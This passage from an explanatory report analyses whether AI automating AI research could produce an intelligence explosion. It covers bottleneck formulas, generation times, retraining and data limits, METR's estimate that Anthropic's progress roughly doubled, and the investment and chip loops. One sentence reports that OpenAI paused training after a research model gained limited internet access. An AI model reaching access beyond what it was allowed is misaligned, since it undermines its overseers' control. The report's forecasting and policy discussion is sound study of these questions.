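maximum speedup = 1 ÷ share of the work that still needs people

The actual speedup will be lower if AI needs time to do its part. If it works ten times as fast as a person, it does its 90 hours of work in nine, so the project takes 19 hours and the speedup is only 5.3.

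At a company, reaching even the tenfold limit depends on people changing jobs. Suppose ten researchers each handle a different kind of task, all equally necessary, and an AI takes over nine of those kinds of task. If the nine displaced researchers can learn the remaining one, ten people now do what one did before, and research can go ten times as fast. If they can't, research goes no faster, because it still has to wait for the one person doing the remaining task.

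Researchers can also exceed the tenfold limit by relying less on the work that only people can do. A team that is short of human judgement about which experiment is most promising could have AI run a hundred cheap ones instead, if it has the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula that allows for this:

maximum speedup = (1 ÷ human share)^(1/(1−σ))

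In this formula, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If people still do 10% of the work, the limit is tenfold when σ is 0, a hundredfold when it is 0.5, and about 370-fold when it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Reaching any of these limits would take unlimited AI labour.

The limit that human work imposes also rises as AI learns to do more. Tadepalli shows that the loop could keep accelerating even if AI never did quite all of the research, as long as the human share shrank quickly enough. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would have to at least double both the work that a chip can do on automated tasks and the limit that human work imposes. If only the chip's work grew that fast, people would become the bottleneck. If only the limit did, AI could do more kinds of task, but the same chips would have to cover all of them, leaving too few AIs doing research.

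Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of task length and assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. On METR's set of tasks, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, so a human share of 10% would drop to 4% and then to 1.6%. By this estimate, doubling research effort raises the human limit elevenfold, far more than the loop needs. The same doubling improves efficiency only 2.1-fold, barely more than the loop needs.

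Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. Slow progress in efficiency was the only obstacle in 37%, and hard-to-automate work was the only obstacle in 7%. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The simulations also leave out any shortage of chips for experiments and training, and including one could only lower the figure.

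The reassuring result about human work assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. But an experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which experiment to run for a month on the company's chips. Tadepalli's method would place that decision among the first tasks AI could do, though it may be among the last if Ord is right about research judgement.

Even if AI did nearly all the research, it might be able to improve only some parts of the software. Suppose half of the computation in training goes into a process that AI can improve and half into one it can't. Cutting the first half to nothing would only double overall efficiency. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, it can get at most twice as good. They expect AI research to have "growth spurts", in which progress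 accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at, then slows when the other parts limit it. A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence that superintelligence was close.

### The time each generation takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one cycle the "generation time" and argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

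Ord's example comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so on paper the computers become infinitely fast on a definite date.

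Ord proves that this requires generation times to shrink towards zero so fast that their total is finite, and the improvements to add up to more than any limit. Shrinking towards zero is not enough. If successive generations took 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, the total would still grow without limit, so only finitely many generations would be finished by any given date.

If no generation can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each one adds. It can still grow faster than exponentially. Suppose each generation takes six months, and the first is ten times better than its predecessor, the second a hundred times and the third a thousand times. Capability then rises a millionfold in eighteen months and is still accelerating, but it never becomes infinite. Ord thinks this kind of growth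 is much more likely than growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print chips. Improving pre-training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Ord suggests that progress would speed up while generation times were falling, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth once they stopped falling, and then level off.

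The gap between AGI and superintelligence could be short even without an asymptote, because superintelligence doesn't require infinite capability. Ord points out that research only ten times as fast as today's would produce a decade of progress each year. But a minimum generation time does set a minimum gap. If superintelligence were five generations beyond AGI and each took at least three months, the gap would be at least fifteen months. Faster research could shorten that minimum only by making each generation a bigger improvement, so that the company needed fewer.

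Training is the most obvious limit on how short each cycle of AI improvement can get, since a frontier model takes about three months to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without preventing it. By its central estimate, the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company could achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of training a better model. The pace would then double after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take about 20% longer.

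Retraining matters more if the loop is fast. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency without retraining. Retraining raises that to about 3.6, an increase of nearly 40%. In Forethought's most aggressive scenario, it raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

The delay is also longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought modelled this case in a spreadsheet, starting with AI research already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before AI capability in the model becomes infinite.

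| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. A company could avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model with further training or better tools, or by making it cheaper to run.

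Forethought and Ord disagree about how far training times can fall. In its simple calculation, Forethought assumes that a company can keep halving them by splitting the work among more chips, but it accepts that the delay could be much longer if this stops working. Ord expects that to happen at some point. Their forecasts would be similar early in the loop, because the first few halvings of a three-month run are the most plausible.

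### Running out of good data

High-quality human text may run out later this decade even without an intelligence explosion, and faster progress might seem to need data even faster.

Forethought replies that the loop doesn't need a growing amount of data. Software improvements include methods that learn the same things from fewer examples, and researchers can reuse one dataset for any number of experiments. Forethought takes two other problems with data more seriously.

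The loop could slow or stop because training data will be harder to improve once AI is better than people. Companies now select the best writing from the internet and pay experts to show how they work. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Companies also turn existing software into exercises by having an AI try to rebuild it. All these methods draw on skills that people already have, so they can't show an AI how to do better than the best people.

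Beyond that level, AI has to make its own training data, either by thinking for longer to improve its answers or by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. Both methods use chips that the company could otherwise use for research.

The other problem is that AI relies on what people have written about AI. Today's models understand the transformer thanks to millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. If an AI invents a successor, there will be no such material to learn from. Current models need many examples to learn a new idea, so the next model might be worse than human experts at using the invention. Forethought calls the resources needed to fix this a "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing tutorials itself, but models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing.

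Forethought expects both problems to slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. It argues that they slow every stage by about the same proportion. For example, three successive improvements might take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with plenty of good data. If a shortage made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each would still be quicker than the last.

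That conclusion fails if the data shortage slows each improvement by a larger factor than the last. If the first improvement took 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third about 3.4 times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. This is quite possible where answers are hard to check, because each generation's work would be harder to judge than the last. It is less likely in the parts of AI research where a company can measure whether a new method works. The shortage may therefore slow the loop less than it slows AI's progress in other subjects.

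A superhuman AI researcher would still have to learn those subjects before it counted as a superintelligence. Forethought thinks it would first invent a way to learn from as few examples as people need. If a thousand people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in every job. That might be enough to match the people recorded, but probably not to far exceed them.

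### Slowing down on purpose

A company or government could also stop the loop deliberately. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Axios reported that an earlier pause, announced on 18 August, stopped some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for two weeks.

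These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop part of its most valuable work for safety reasons. They are little evidence of whether it would stop for long enough to widen the gap between AGI and superintelligence much, because both were short and a pause adds only its own length to the gap. Pausing would also sacrifice more progress during an intelligence explosion. At ten times today's pace, an eleven-day pause would give up nearly four months of progress at the current rate, and a company would be more reluctant to do that if its rivals kept going.

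Rules that applied to every company would reduce that pressure. Ord lists several possible restrictions on self-improving AI, including a monthly limit on capability gains, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some methods. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allow further development only with adequate safety measures, and work with data centres on ways to pause particular AI research jobs.

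A legal limit on the speed of AI progress could determine the gap between AGI and superintelligence almost by itself. If superintelligence takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AGI, a limit of one tenfold increase a year would keep them at least four years apart, however fast the loop could otherwise run. But regulators would have to measure effective compute, and a company could make its AI more capable in ways their measure missed.

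Enforcement would be difficult too. The software loop needs no new chips, so a company could speed up without buying or building anything outsiders would notice. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving, and Ord suggests adding their generation times. Countries that agreed to slow down would need ways to check on one another. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favoured.

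Rules to slow or stop the software feedback loop would probably have to exist before the loop sped up. If AI made several years of progress in one year, superintelligence could arrive before a legislature passed its first bill on the subject.

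## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI can speed up research without doing all of it. If the software feedback loop works, progress should already be getting faster at companies whose researchers rely heavily on AI.

Labour uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes researchers work, can be much larger than the resulting speedup in AI progress. A researcher who can code an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run.

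### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

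Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

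The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, to put unreleased and public models on the same timeline. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it thinks, AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR calls this figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two of the interviews. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and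 that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

People are still in charge of AI research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access in future if it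 criticised the redactions.

Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The two organisations relied on much of the same data, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

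### What the benchmark scores can support

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the choice of scale, which matters more. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so comparing an early gain with a later one requires an assumption about how much harder the later tasks are. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the speedup ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

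The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because the best models already get most of the answers right. Based on METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure.

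Anthropic's models may instead have made a single jump and then kept improving at the old pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with the jump at Mythos, a more powerful class of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026. But he argues that the unreleased models rule it out, since they kept improving quickly afterwards. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump and a faster pace afterwards could still both have occurred. A forum user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits quite well.

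A one-time jump worth a year of AI progress would bring both AGI and superintelligence a year closer and leave the gap between them unchanged. If progress instead stayed twice as fast, the gap would halve.

Even a lasting acceleration can have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which came from a better way to train AI. Developers can find such methods without any feedback loop. Benchmark scores can't show what caused an acceleration, so METR's claim that AI caused most of the latest one rests on its interviews and the redacted evidence.

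### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, estimates how much more.

Cotra starts from the definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose effective compute used to grow by one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year, with half an order of magnitude coming from training compute and half from algorithms. If growth doubles to two orders of magnitude a year while training compute still contributes half of one, algorithms must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.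 Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speedup is and how much of it AI caused.

Next, she allows for the chips that researchers need for experiments. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra speed has to come from labour, so:

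labour uplift = (speedup in algorithmic progress)²

A speedup of 2 to 3 then needs a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this the uplift is now about ten, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less.

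Under the growth equation, this requirement could rise quickly. Suppose algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year and now improve 2.5 times as fast. With λ at 1/2 and β at 1/3, the company needs a labour uplift of about 6 at first, 11 after six months and 19 after a year. If the uplift stayed at 6, progress would slow again.

A tenfold uplift helps more than having ten times as many researchers, because that many people would get in one another's way. Cotra compares the uplift to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. The uplift has to apply to the whole job, including thinking, meetings and programming.

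The calculation squares the speedup in algorithms, so it magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to METR's range, assuming that AI caused all the acceleration and that algorithms previously contributed between half and two-thirds of progress.

| Speedup in overall AI progress | Speedup in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
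| 1.1 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

METR's benchmark analyses are therefore compatible with almost any labour uplift, from barely noticeable to more than twentyfold. The calculation also assumes that if AECI grows twice as fast, effective compute does too, which is true only if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of AECI points.

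### More chips for experiments

Cotra's second step could be wrong even if METR's estimate is exactly right. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test many more ideas, their company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

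Anthropic could have done so. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic therefore had many more chips to share out, but the total doesn't show how much went to research, and steady growth in spending wouldn't by itself explain a sudden change of pace.

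Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the total to AI and 36% to research compute, with the other 20% unexplained.

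The required labour uplift would also be much smaller. If research compute rises above its old trend by the same factor as labour, a 2.5-fold speedup in algorithms requires only a 2.5-fold labour uplift, rather than the 6.25-fold in Cotra's calculation. Some of the interviews support this account. One researcher told METR that the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, not code.

Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic can get extra research compute without paying a higher price for each unit. In practice, Anthropic may have to take chips from training or from customers, and each additional chip it takes would cost it more. AI would then deserve more of the credit. But Tadepalli calculates that the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's share to reach 80%.

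METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra chips because the chips were useful only once AI could write the experiments. That is a reasonable way to explain Anthropic's past year, but it is less useful for predicting the software feedback loop, which has to speed up with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's acceleration happened while its spending on computing was quadrupling each year, so it doesn't show how fast progress would have been without the new chips.

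### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development led by AI rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that would let the public follow how fast AI is building its successors.

If AI leads 26% of the work, then doing that share instantly would make research at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), unless AI also helped people with the other 74%. The limit would be about 2.2 times if tasks could replace one another as easily as Tadepalli assumed in his earlier simulations. A tenfold labour uplift would therefore have to come mainly from AI helping with research that people still lead.

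AI may save a lot of time on the work it leads, or very little if someone has to find and correct its mistakes. The share of work that AI leads therefore doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research.

Code output is another indirect measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that the figures are unaudited and came days after Anthropic filed to go public. A company selling shares may want its AI to look powerful, but Anthropic also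 had a reason to play down the acceleration, because crossing its own risk threshold would draw attention from regulators.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole, in a note that METR (2026) published in July. His simplest formula is:

labour uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with coding, so the true figure could be higher.

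Kwa's result hardly depends on how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, ranging only from 2.75 to 2.91. If extra code were worth little without more thinking and planning, researchers would spend less of their time coding, and could produce eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously. That speedup would leave them far more time for other work, so they would still gain a lot overall. If AI mainly speeds up less important code, the range falls to 2.33 to 2.66.

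The quality of the code matters more. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value. By Kwa's formula, the uplift would then be about 1.6.

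Kwa's own central estimate is around 2.5, far below Cotra's ten. But Kwa's estimate covers coding tools in the spring, while Cotra's covers all kinds of help in the autumn. Both can be right only if AI became much more useful within a few months.

### Why people misjudge their own speedup

Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift from AI in April. In October, staff answered informal polls with emoji reactions, and their average estimate for the company's best internal model was about twelvefold. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her estimate of tenfold.

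METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its early 2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had weaker models and less practice with them than Anthropic's staff have now, so AI is unlikely to be slowing Anthropic down. But the experiment shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

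People can also be right about their speed and still overestimate what they gain from it. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value separately. Someone may use AI to finish ten extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, then count all the time those tasks would have taken by hand as time saved. A twelvefold speedup measured that way might add only a little to what an AI company learns about training better models.

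Greenblatt's definition of labour uplift, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, avoids this problem. AI provides a fourfold uplift if Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything they do. He thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful in April. He guessed that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a fivefold uplift.

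Formal surveys and experiments have problems too. Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) considered the results little evidence either way because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Randomised experiments are harder to run now that developers depend on AI. METR (2026) quotes one developer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because they might have to do them without AI. An experiment that leaves out such tasks will underestimate how much AI helps.

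METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which removes that choice. In a pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

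This figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't include any uplift Opus 4.6 already gave over working without AI. It is good evidence that better models speed up at least some research tasks. But the pilot used one short task with a clear score, the kind of work AI does best, and its result can't show how much faster a whole company became.

### Whether the pace will keep rising

The evidence as a whole makes it likely that the feedback loop, in which AI helps people build better AI that then helps them more, has begun before AGI. METR's estimate is uncertain, but it would take an unusual combination of errors for AI to be having no effect on Anthropic's progress.

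It is much less clear whether the loop can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published about six weeks before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to maintain its own progress. He thinks that impressive benchmark results turn into much smaller gains in real research, and that each further advance takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies.

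Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. If the speedup is close to twofold, METR's results weaken that part of his case by showing some acceleration. They do little to weaken his main argument, because AI could double the pace of research once and still improve too slowly to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

On Cotra's own assumptions, a second doubling would take a much larger labour uplift than the first. Suppose again that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally. Doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 9. Reaching four times the old pace requires them to improve seven times as fast, which takes an uplift of 49. These figures assume that experiment compute stays on its old trend, and they don't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

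But the uplift may be rising quickly enough. If the polls were right and it tripled between April and October, another nine months at that rate would take it from 9 to 49. Cotra thinks the reasonable default is that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can keep adding chips for research. If so, the forecast depends on Anthropic continuing to get them.

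METR's main result doesn't show which of these views is right, because it compares the average pace of progress before and after October 2025. The later average is faster, but the pace could still be rising, have levelled off or be about to fall. A better test would be whether progress speeds up again over the following year, and by how much for a given increase in research compute.

Even without further acceleration, a doubled pace would shorten a three-year gap between AGI and superintelligence to eighteen months. But that calculation applies a speedup measured on well-specified tasks to every skill that superintelligence needs. If nobody can reliably score the last missing skills, such as asking good scientific questions or running a business, Anthropic's models could keep improving twice as fast on benchmarks without shortening the gap much.

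## How money, chips and robots could link the milestones

Anthropic could give its researchers more chips in 2026 because customers and investors paid for them. This is also a feedback loop, but it runs through the economy. Companies spend the money they earn from AI on computing power, which makes AI better. AI could also increase the supply of chips, first by helping to design better ones and later by running robots that build the factories. If these loops are strong, AI's effects on the economy would bring AGI and superintelligence closer.

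### Revenue that pays for computing power

The investment loop has four steps:

1. A company sells the use of its AI.
2. It spends the revenue on more chips, along with money from investors who expect more revenue later.
3. It uses some of the chips to serve customers and the rest to train better models.
4. Customers pay more for the better models, because they can do more valuable work.

Todd shows how strong the incentive to buy chips could become. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but can do a knowledge worker's job might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Doubling a company's computing power could also more than double its revenue, since the company could run twice as many copies of its AI and make each copy smarter. Todd notes that frontier companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold.

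Those growth rates are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. AI software was also improving quickly over the same period, which would have raised revenue even without more chips, so the figures don't show how much a company would earn from extra chips alone.

Revenue has since grown faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, mostly because of Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). By the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes'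 *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

This pace may not last. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by 4.4, well short of 12. Anthropic has warned investors that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

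For now, Anthropic's revenue almost covers its costs, even with its huge computing bill. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. Most of the risk falls on the companies that build data centres, because they have to spend money years before they can earn it back.

Those companies' spending has risen quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. With Oracle, they are set to spend up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet alone expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, puts the AI build-out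 at 3.6% of the American economy, compared with 2.2% for the railways at their peak.

### Where the money could run out

In the first nine months of 2026, the same five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. This had not happened before in records going back to 2011, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). A year earlier, the five had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending.

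They are covering the difference by selling shares, borrowing and returning less money to shareholders. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion from share sales in June. Oracle doesn't expect its cash flow after capital spending to turn positive again until 2028, according to IT之家's Chinese report *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). The companies have now committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count described in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026), though some of the payments are decades away and not all are for AI.

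The investment loop therefore depends partly on revenue that investors expect but companies haven't yet earned. Investors could lose confidence and slow the loop even while AI is still improving. There are some signs of this. New debt raised for AI worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. When Meta's cash flow turned negative, its shares fell 7% in a day. The company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, however, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

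But the biggest companies can still raise money. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds at the end of October. Demand is also strong, since Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year. Weaker borrowers are more exposed. A few months of falling debt sales is too little to tell whether lenders have stopped temporarily or for good.

Anthropic's contracts show how much the loop depends on continued growth. The company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. After the first year, payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030, far more than Anthropic's annual sales at their October rate. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for computing power it doesn't use.

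Extra spending doesn't always buy proportionally more computing power. Memory chips are scarce. The market researcher IDC said in a forecast, reported by Android Authority in December 2026, that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. The price of renting AI chips normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but until they do, some of the extra spending goes toward paying more for the same chips.

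Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth factors (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms) can be used to estimate roughly how a funding squeeze would change the time between AGI and superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AGI, and that AI doesn't speed up growth in any of the three.

| What keeps improving | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
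|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 3.8 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with level investment | 4.5-fold | 6.1 |
| Hardware and investment, with no better algorithms | 3.75-fold | 7.0 |

If investment merely stopped growing, the gap would be more than two years longer, and AGI would also arrive later.

### Better chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI could increase the supply of computing power. One is the chip-technology loop, in which AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better designs and methods let existing factories produce more powerful chips. Companies use those chips to train and run better AI, which then does more and better chip research.

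The delay in this loop is longer than the roughly three months it takes to train a frontier model. Manufacturers need months to add new technology to their factories and many more months to make a large stock of new chips. The delay varies with the kind of improvement. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but ASML has to build and install a new machine before anyone can use it.

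Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than AI research. Much of the expertise in chip research passes from experienced engineers to junior ones and never reaches the AI companies as training data. Chip research is also more varied, and researchers have to test many ideas with physical experiments. An AI company has full records of its own work and can test most software ideas on a computer.

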